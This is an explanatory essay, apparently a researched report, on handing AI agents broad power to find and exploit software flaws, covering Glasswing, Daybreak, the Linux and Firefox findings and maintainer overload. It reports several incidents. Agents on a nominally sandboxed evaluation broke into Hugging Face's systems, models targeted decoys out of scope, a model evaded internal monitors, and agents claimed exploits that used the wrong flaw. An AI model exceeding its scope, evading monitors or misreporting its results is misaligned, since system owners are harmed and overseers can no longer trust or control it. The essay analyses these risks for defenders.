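# Should a powerful AI system be given broad power to find and exploit software flaws when its behaviour cannot be fully controlled?

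## What power is handed over, and what "not fully controlled" means

AI models can now search a program's code for security flaws, write working attacks on those flaws and draft repairs, on a scale that human specialists cannot match. In 2026 developers gave selected defenders access to the most capable of these models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, through a programme called Daybreak. An organisation with this access must decide whether to use a system that finds flaws in its software better than its own staff can, when it cannot guarantee that the system will stay within its instructions.

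The developers do not offer that guarantee either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, reports that Astra keeps to its limits better than its predecessor did. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

For example, a few hundred clinics might use a booking system that lets patients log in and download numbered appointment letters. When someone requests letter 5012, the program checks that they have logged in but not that the letter is theirs. Anyone with an account can therefore read a stranger's letters by changing the number.

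The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not permit. A short script that tries every number in turn and saves the results would be an exploit, meaning working code or a series of steps that uses a vulnerability. The flaw is a zero-day, with no fix available, until the maker of the booking system learns about it.

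The maker repairs the vulnerability with a patch, a change to the software that removes it, here perhaps a single added line. The danger continues after the patch is released because some clinics will take months to install it, and meanwhile anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what the maker fixed. At those clinics the flaw is now an n-day, one that is publicly known or already repaired by the maker but still open. This is why a responsible finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a repair or a deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

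The AI system here is an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and using tools. To look for flaws in the booking system, it would read the code, start a copy of the program, log in as one made-up patient and request another patient's letter. The sensible place to do this is a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems.

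### Why defenders build exploits

If the agent only reads the code and reports the missing check, the maintainer still doesn't know how serious the flaw is. The letter numbers might be long random strings that nobody could guess, or another part of the program might block the request. A maintainer with two hundred such reports has to decide which to fix first, and often the only convincing way to find out is to ask for the letter and see whether it arrives, which means building an exploit. With subtler flaws, such as errors in how a program handles memory, most of the work can be in turning a suspected flaw into an exploit that gives an attacker control of the whole machine.

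Defensive and offensive skill are largely the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the capabilities the company treats as potentially dangerous, puts cyberdefence and cyberoffence in a single category. Because of this overlap, filters that screen out attackers can also block legitimate defensive work, as OpenAI concedes in its description of Daybreak, so one access tier (Daybreak Blue) removes them. For another tier (Daybreak Red), the company trained a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often on certain tasks that serve both attack and defence.

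A test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how little separates attacking software from defending it. OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measured how well the model could build exploits for them. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI then began disclosing to V8's maintainers.

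Attackers and defenders both need to find the flaw and confirm that it can be exploited. An attacker also has to get in and stay unnoticed, while a defender has to write a patch that does not disrupt the clinic's work.

### Five grades of delegation

Letting a system loose on software can mean very different things. The arrangements fall into five grades, from the least power to the most:

1. Reading code. The agent gets a copy of the booking system's source code and returns a list of suspected flaws. It runs nothing.
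2. Building exploits in a sandbox. The agent attacks a private copy full of fictional patients to show which of the suspected flaws are real. "Exploit validation" is one of the uses for which OpenAI offers Daybreak Red.
3. Writing patches for people to approve. OpenAI has sent the maintainers of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) 304 critical findings with proposed patches, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Whether to accept a proposed patch is the maintainers' decision.
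4. Testing live systems with permission. The agent probes systems that people are using, and the owner has agreed to it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced an exercise of roughly this kind on itself: researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models, alongside its own staff, to challenge the company's defences.
5. Acting on live systems without approval of each step. At three in the morning the agent notices someone downloading letters in bulk, blocks the account, patches the server and restarts it. The clinic's staff read about it at breakfast.

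The grades differ in what prevents a mistake from causing real damage. When an agent only reads code, the worst direct results are a few wasted hours or a leaked list of flaws. When it tests exploits in a sandbox, safety depends on the sandbox containing them. When it proposes patches, safety depends on a reviewer understanding each change, which is hard if the agent knows the software better than the reviewer does.

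On live systems the main protection is the scope, meaning which systems the owner has authorised the agent to touch and which actions it may take. At grade 4 people can still stop a risky step before it happens. At grade 5 the only protections are the agent keeping to its scope and whatever automatic monitoring the owner runs. Monitoring can fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

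A grade describes what the owner permits, but the agent may be able to reach more, so an owner who chooses a low grade still relies on technical barriers to contain the agent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a cyber evaluation, nominally a grade 2 task, when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had authorised work on live systems.

### Three ways in which control can be incomplete

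An agent may misread its scope. Suppose the clinics tell it to test "the booking system and everything connected to it", and the booking system sends its letters to an outside printing firm. The instruction doesn't make clear whether the firm's server is included. A human tester would probably call someone to ask. An agent that tests the server without asking has taken an out-of-scope action, meaning one that its authorisation did not cover, whether or not the agent knew it. Training the model to be more obedient would not help much, because it was already following the instruction as it understood it. A more exact scope would help, and so would blocking the agent's network access to the firm's server.

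An agent may also knowingly exceed its scope, despite a limit in its instructions or a refusal it has just received, because the forbidden route looks like a way to finish the job. One OpenAI test isolates this behaviour by starting each trial immediately after an automatic reviewer has rejected an action, so the model has seen the refusal. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer in this test.

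In another test, OpenAI gave models the hardest problems from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and added honeypots, which are decoy targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra targeted them in none.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the November 2026 announcement of a specialised model, advertises that the model is trained to stay within the scope researchers set. On a honeypot test the model did so 99.93% of the time without safety prompts, against 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. That is seven failures in every ten thousand runs. A single clinic might never see one, but a developer running agents by the hundred thousand would see dozens if the rate carried over to ordinary work. It is unclear whether it would, because honeypot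 tests deliberately tempt the model. When an agent touches a decoy, that alone also doesn't show whether it ignored the limit or misunderstood it.

The remaining possibility is that someone uses the system to do harm. A thief might log in with a stolen account and ask for an exploit, or an outsider might word a request so that the model fails to refuse it (a jailbreak). On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up those refusals, so fewer attempts should succeed in practice than these figures suggest. In such cases the system may be doing exactly what its user tells it to do, but the wrong person is controlling it.

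*Path to Astra* names two pathways to severe harm: malicious users and unauthorised, misaligned actions by the model. Misreading should be listed separately because it needs a different remedy. Even a well-meaning agent will attack the wrong company if its list of addresses is wrong.

The case for caution does not depend on the system having hostile aims, though such aims would make all of these problems worse. An agent may exceed its scope because it misread it, or do so knowingly but only to pursue the assigned task past the point where it should have stopped. A user with hostile aims may also misuse a system that has none.

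Human testers are not fully controlled either. Contractors misread contracts, some enter systems they shouldn't, and a few take bribes, yet companies still hire them. So the fact that an AI system cannot be fully controlled does not settle the question by itself. But a contractor usually works on one job at a time and has a career to lose. An AI agent can run in hundreds of copies, all with the same weakness, and may take several more steps before anyone checks what it has done.

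### How capable the systems are

The best outside measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

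AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, luck could account for some of the rise from three to six. The later version also completed AISI's other simulated attack, which no model had done before, and that is stronger evidence of progress.

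These were easy targets. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were at work, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but cannot be sure about well-defended ones. This limits the finding, but a clinic with one overworked IT technician could still be at risk.

The pace of improvement is harder to measure. AISI also tracks the length of task, in expert working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. By that point the tasks were becoming too easy to measure further progress. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

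OpenAI grades its own models, and two of its levels, High and Critical, come up often in the debate. Both concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "hardened" target has strong protections against attack.

| Level | The model can do either of these | What the 2025 framework requires |
|---|---|---|
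| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets; or automate the finding and exploiting of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations | Security controls during development; safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems and without human help; or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from nothing more than a general goal | Safeguards even during development; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |

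Critical differs from High mainly in the range of systems a model can attack and how independently it can do so. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out an end-to-end attack on a hardened target by itself. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could no longer rule out Critical capabilities, and on 1 September it gave Astra its first Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working chains of exploits. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so the rating required some judgement.

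OpenAI also made that judgement itself, under a framework it began to revise after the Hugging Face break-in, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The levels rate only what a model can do "with the right tools and access", in OpenAI's words. The owner supplies that access, so a Critical model allowed only to read code is still a grade 1 delegation.

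GPT-6 Cyber, released to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November, is also rated Critical. CNA reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model helped researchers find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and build working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Of the Linux vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown, so a working exploit for each existed before the maintainers knew about the flaw. The model still failed against fully hardened targets in one set of challenges and solved none of the 15 hardest cases, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an Italian summary of the system card.

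## From a found flaw to a repaired system: what delegation has delivered

OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits protect nobody until someone reports the flaws, writes patches that work, releases them and gets the people who run Linux to install them. AI systems have made it far cheaper to find a flaw and prove that it is real, but the later steps still move at roughly human speed, so flaws pile up there.

### What the Linux run found and what it cost

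On a university server, every student might have an ordinary account that can store files and run programs. A flaw in the kernel could let one student become the administrator ("root") and read everyone's exam marks. Security researchers call this local privilege escalation, and all 948 exploits are of this kind. None of them lets a stranger in from the internet, because the attacker must already have some access to the machine, though a stolen student password would be enough.

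OpenAI ran its system on the latest kernel in mid-October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). One group of agents picked out the code an ordinary user can reach, and another read that code for flaws. Other agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw on an isolated virtual machine, then built exploits against machines with a Linux desktop's normal protections switched on. Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026), a Polish account of OpenAI's results, gives the cost of each step.

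| Step | Result | Time | Cost in API credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | 5,034 targets, about 7% of the kernel's code | – | $3,426 |
| Looking for flaws | 2,308 suspected flaws | 12 hours | $316,549 |
| Reproducing them | 1,724 confirmed flaws | 30 hours | $73,330 |
| Building exploits | 1,169 root exploits covering 948 distinct flaws, plus 291 demonstrations of information leaks | – | $775,929 |

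The whole run cost $1,213,430. About $44,000 of that went to work not listed in the table, presumably including writing patches. The total comes to $1,280 for each of the 948 exploitable flaws, or about $2,060 for each of the 588 previously unknown flaws if only those are counted. Stopping after the reproduction step, which confirms a flaw but doesn't produce an exploit, would have cost about $230 per confirmed flaw.

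In July the same system, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 root exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each, according to ENTER.CO's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*. The price per exploit had fallen by more than half in three months, even though Linux developers had spent those months fixing flaws.

OpenAI compares its costs with the prizes at two hacking contests, which have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a Linux exploit of this type. At those prices, the 948 exploits from October would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. This estimate shouldn't carry much weight, because contests pay such sums for scarce exploits, and nobody would buy 948 of them. Google's kernelCTF, which rewards researchers for breaking a hardened version of the kernel, is a better comparison. It has accepted 26 exploits of previously unknown flaws in 2026. On an adapted version of the same target, OpenAI's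 system produced 21 in 112 hours for $32,936. OpenAI's estimate that these would earn about $1.5 million assumes that Google would accept them all.

All of these costs are for computing. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes them as a ceiling because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper. But they don't include pay for the researchers who check the results or the Linux developers who receive them.

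The checking proved necessary. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. A maintainer who received one of those reports could have fixed the flaw it described without stopping the exploit. OpenAI tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw. Its researchers still review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the maintainers.

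### Which Linux flaws has anyone repaired?

Press accounts differ on this. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* credits the model with the repairs. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays CyberScoop's account that the owners had been told of all the flaws and had patched them, and TechCrunch's description of the 948 as "potential issues". OpenAI probably added to the confusion by calling its own post "A thousand fewer paths to root", a title reported in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026).

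The 948 are flaws for which OpenAI has a working exploit, so "potential issues", of which there were 2,308, is too weak a term for them. OpenAI's system drafted a patch for each of the 948, but Infobae points out that these were only proposals, so calling the flaws "patched" overstates what was done. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the 948, about 6%, in the main version of the kernel, through their own work rather than with OpenAI's patches. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and people were discussing 299 in public.

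Other people had already fixed or publicly discussed 360 of the 948 flaws, so there is outside confirmation that at least those were real. OpenAI probably subtracted them from the total to get its count of 588 previously unknown flaws. For the rest, outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's word so far. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* also cautions that independent verification is limited.

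A drafted patch can create work too. Spider's Web reports that the model's early patches stopped the demonstration attack but sometimes changed more code than necessary, risked slowing the kernel down or broke the project's conventions. In response, OpenAI gave the model more detailed instructions on writing patches, including a search for variants of the same flaw. Under Linux's rules, the person who submits AI-written code remains legally responsible for every line. Somebody therefore has to understand the patch well enough to vouch for it, which is slow work for code as intricate as the kernel's.

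### Project Glasswing, April to November

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in early April, it said its Mythos model could find thousands of zero-days on its own, SecurityWeek reported. Outsiders could check very little of this because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a fuller account on 22 May. The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The partners mostly examined their own software and counted the flaws themselves. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the false-alarm rate to be lower than human testers'.

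Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and for these it published figures for each step. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its suspected flaws as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 deserved that rating. More than a third of the checked flaws were therefore either overrated or not real.

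Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including 175 that nobody had vetted, and had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, they had patched 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws of every severity. Together, these counts imply that maintainers had repaired about 14% of the serious flaws and 2% of the rest.

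The well-known security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. The company had a decent answer in May, because finders usually publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, and most of those 90 days still lay ahead. Some maintainers also repair flaws without announcing it, so the count of patches was probably too low. But Anthropic conceded that overloaded maintainers were part of the reason so few flaws had been patched.

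The number of high and critical flaws found roughly tripled, from 10,000 in May's figures to a little over 33,000 in October's. On 6 October Anthropic announced that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October, as CNA reported. The 129,000 isn't comparable with May's figure because it covers flaws of every severity.

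The figure of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey that only 33 organisations answered, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). That is about 3,900 flaws per organisation. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. It may have scaled up from the respondents to the whole membership, since Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations to the original 50. Such scaling would be accurate only if the other organisations had found flaws at a similar rate, but those that found more flaws had more reason to answer the survey.

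Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches for a total of about 135,000 flaws. If each patch repaired one flaw, 7% of the flaws have been repaired. Even if the partners had used every patch on a serious flaw, they would have repaired only 28% of the serious ones. The true share could be higher, because one patch can remove several flaws.

By November, the programme's newness had become a less convincing excuse for how few flaws had been fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. The ledger covered 7,349 of the 37,966 findings Anthropic claimed. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, Garrity counted 5,276 distinct flaws. Maintainers had received reports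 on nearly all of them and had fixed 217.

Garrity prefers to compare the 217 with all 37,966 claimed findings, which gives 0.6%. That is harsh, because most of those findings are unchecked suspicions, and maintainers can't repair flaws they haven't heard about. Of the flaws that maintainers knew about, the share is about 4%. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings since September and marked only 15 as fixed in that time. Poor bookkeeping may explain some of the low count, since Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk. In September, VulnCheck had already been unable to reconcile the entries with the 421 fixes that Anthropic claimed. Still, it would take a great many unrecorded repairs to raise the share substantially.

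Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, even though it runs on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic says the repairs went faster largely because these companies were fixing software they own, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The figure is Anthropic's own, but it fits the rest of the evidence that projects usually lack somebody with the time and authority to accept the repair, and rarely lack a better model.

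### Firefox, where the chain has worked

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, provides the best outside evidence that delegation can lead to repairs. Its own security engineers confirm and repair the flaws.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks early in 2026, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. Mozilla then built its own system for these searches. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. In November, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity.

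Here too, accounts of the repairs differ. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* says Mozilla patched all 81 flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says "many", and Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026) says more than 60. The last two are consistent, so the safest reading is that Mozilla patched most of the flaws but probably not all. Even 60 out of 81 would be a far higher repair rate than any in Glasswing's open-source ledger.

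Mozilla engineers Brian Grinstead and Christian Holler told InfoQ (2026) that they could work so quickly because Claude's bug reports came with small test cases, detailed demonstrations and candidate patches, whereas most AI-written reports are garbage. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that earlier experiments produced too many false alarms to be practical. This changed once the agent could write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard those it could not reproduce. Mozilla's experience supports the case for grade 2, where the agent tests its suspicions in a sandbox.

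It is less clear how much safer Firefox now is. Grinstead described it as one of the most hardened codebases in the world at the start of 2026, yet after several rounds of repair a newer model still found 81 serious flaws. This could mean that every round removes real dangers, or that so many flaws remain that removing a few hundred barely matters. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, doubts that future models will uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability. If he is right, Mozilla could eventually deplete the supply of flaws, though it hadn't done so by November.

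Google provides less outside confirmation. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine, and reported them to Google, but OpenAI's own researchers validated them. Google does have the staff to fix bugs in large numbers. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026).

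### The people who receive the reports

Few projects have Google's staff. Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a small program for transferring data that runs inside a wide range of devices. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list* reports that the project announced in January 2026 that it would stop paying for bug reports because it was being flooded with AI-written junk.

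Glasswing's reports were supposed to be better. Stenberg said in November that he had received 45 of them. He had examined 34, using Anthropic's scanner and other tools, and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real, whereas more than half of the reports Stenberg examined were false. Thirty-four reports on one carefully audited program can't refute a rate measured across thousands of findings. But even if that rate is right, a maintainer can still receive a batch that is mostly false.

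The problem may get worse, because Anthropic has too few people to check its findings. In October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, and has released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Some maintainers will welcome this, but it moves the work from a wealthy company to people who are often unpaid. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers instead review findings before maintainers see them. This spares maintainers the extra work, but OpenAI's engineers can fall behind too.

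Linux has far more people than cURL but has also struggled. Two years ago its private security mailing list received two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it received five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Most were sound, but many researchers were running the same tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws, and they couldn't see each other's reports because the list was private. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". The project now tells people to treat flaws found with AI as public and report them openly to the relevant maintainers. This reduces duplication but gives up much of the secrecy that coordinated disclosure depends on.

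Even correct reports vary widely in value. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one development cycle were low-priority changes driven by AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* (2026). "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote. Maintainers have started to delete old drivers that hardly anyone uses, because agents keep finding flaws in them that someone must investigate. Deleting unused code is also a good security measure.

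There are signs of improvement. In November Torvalds passed on a report from the maintainer of the part of Linux that lets programs run small pieces of code inside the kernel. The maintainer said that AI-written fixes were arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds called this "lovely if true" and thought that most other areas had not reached that point. This is one maintainer's impression of one part of Linux, but it suggests that agents can help clear the backlog they have created, provided that someone competent checks the patches.

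### Installing the repairs

Administrators have many more patches to install than they used to. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities across all software in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to ENTER.CO. Microsoft has said its number of new patches will "continue trending larger for some time". One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

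Not every patch is urgent. In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) reviewed 481 kernel flaws added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities since the start of July. None generally justified an emergency update, though a few were urgent for particular kinds of machine. An administrator who updates everything on a regular schedule could therefore have kept to that schedule for most of them. But somebody had to read through all 481 entries to learn this, which the IT technician at a small clinic is not going to do.

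Delays in installing patches are becoming more dangerous. OpenAI's researchers warn that on a system without the latest patches, people should assume a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account can gain root access. On the university server, such an attacker would need only one student's password to take full control. Automatic updates help with browsers and phones, but hospital scanners and power plant control software are harder to update because their owners have to test each patch first and may not be able to switch the machines off.

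### A store of unrepaired flaws

When agents find flaws faster than people repair them, someone has to keep a list of the unrepaired ones. Anyone who steals the list gets its findings without paying for the search. A list that includes exploits is worth even more to a thief, because building exploits took almost two-thirds of the money in OpenAI's Linux run.

If the 304 critical findings were all that OpenAI had reported to the Linux maintainers by 5 November, it had still not reported at least 284 of the 588 previously unknown flaws, and it had a working exploit for each. Anthropic's ledger contained 193 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported, and the company had some 30,000 further findings outside the ledger. A list of unconfirmed flaws is only slightly less useful to a thief, since in OpenAI's run it cost about $32 per suspected flaw to find out which ones were real.

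The partners have their own lists, each showing where one company's products are weak. Bug databases, email accounts and outside reviewers' laptops may all hold copies.

Stores of this kind have leaked before. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later attackers used one of them in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many victims had not installed it.

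That case differs from Glasswing because the agency kept its flaws secret in order to use them, while Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to get rid of theirs. But a list of flaws is just as easy to steal when its owner wants them fixed. Some maintainers have reasonably asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly, but the unreported flaws would then be stored on Anthropic's computers instead of in the maintainers' inboxes. The stockpile shrinks only if someone repairs the flaws, or if the finder searches no faster than others can repair them. A developer could also build exploits only when it needs them to settle a doubt about a flaw, and delete them afterwards.

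### Whether attacks have fallen

All of this work is meant to prevent break-ins, but nobody has shown that there are fewer. ITPro reports that, according to Google's researchers, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has followed a similar path to the number disclosed, which more than doubled during the year. This doesn't prove that delegation has failed, because attackers also have better tools and can learn from every published patch, and the figures might have been worse without the repairs. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure how many attacks succeed, since attackers can use one flaw against a single company or ten thousand.

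Garrity observes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the publicly catalogued flaws from Glasswing. A supporter could say that defenders reached the flaws first, but the evidence also fits a sceptic's explanation that attackers had no interest in them. The sceptic could add that the effort would have been better spent on stolen passwords and old, unpatched servers.

In the clearest case of prevented harm in Anthropic's May update, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That case involved no software flaw. To show a similar benefit from repaired software, researchers would have to compare break-ins at organisations that installed the new patches with break-ins at similar organisations that did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed counts of flaws, exploits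 and patches, but not of patch installations.

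## The argument that attackers will have the same power anyway

A defender who finds the record of repairs disappointing may still feel forced to delegate, because attackers will not wait. The argument runs like this:

1. Attackers will soon have AI systems comparable to the ones defenders have now.
2. With those systems they will find the same flaws.
3. Defenders who search first can repair first.
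4. So if defenders hold back, attackers will reach the flaws while they are still open, and everyone will be worse off.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) base a version of this argument on economics in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. An attack tailored to one victim used to take weeks of skilled work, so criminals saved such attacks for rich targets and used generic tools on everyone else. A clinic with an obscure booking system was fairly safe because attacking it wasn't worth the work. An agent that can try thousands of obscure systems at almost no extra cost can fail nearly every time and still make money. Refusals and filters won't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model, because anyone can download such a model's parameters and train the refusals away. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders must build attacking agents of their own.

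They attach strict conditions. The attacking agents would work only in isolated copies of real systems, with a log of every action. Developers would use the results to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release only those. This is grade 2 of delegation followed by grade 3, so even the whole argument gives no reason yet to use an attacking agent on live systems. The plan for purely defensive agents is also doubtful, since an agent that can explain why code is unsafe has already done much of an attacker's work.

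### How far behind attackers are

Criminals can't join Project Glasswing, so this argument depends heavily on how quickly the models they can get catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

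AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A later test suggests that open models were still far behind in one important skill, developing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart gave several models 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and scored their progress towards a full exploit. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model tested, averaged 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

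Kimi K3 did better on AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it completed once in ten attempts. Someone using the model could already threaten a small, badly defended network. Defenders most want the frontier models for a different skill, which is building exploits for well-protected software.

The Decoder suggests a possible reason for the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Kimi's maker, Moonshot AI, of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few examples of such work in its training data. This is speculation. If it is right, what attackers can do depends partly on what developers release, and it is too strong to say that attackers will have the same power anyway. A clinic can reasonably take attackers' tools as given, since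 it has no influence over them, but a developer can't quite do the same, because rivals may copy its model and thieves may steal it.

Criminals already steal access to models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* describes underground shops that resell access to frontier models, some with their restrictions broken, for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text AI companies use to measure usage). An attacker who buys from these shops doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

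### What attackers did with AI in 2026

The clearest sign of change came on 16 November, when Google's threat researchers described exploit_agent, an AI framework they had found on a server that its operator had left exposed. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and launched it without a human approving each step. The server also held data stolen from victims. Two months earlier, the same researchers had said they knew of no fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

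It is less clear how well exploit_agent worked. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* points out that Google did not show that all of the agent's exploits succeeded or that every stage of each break-in ran without people. A comment in one of the operator's files called it a pilot.

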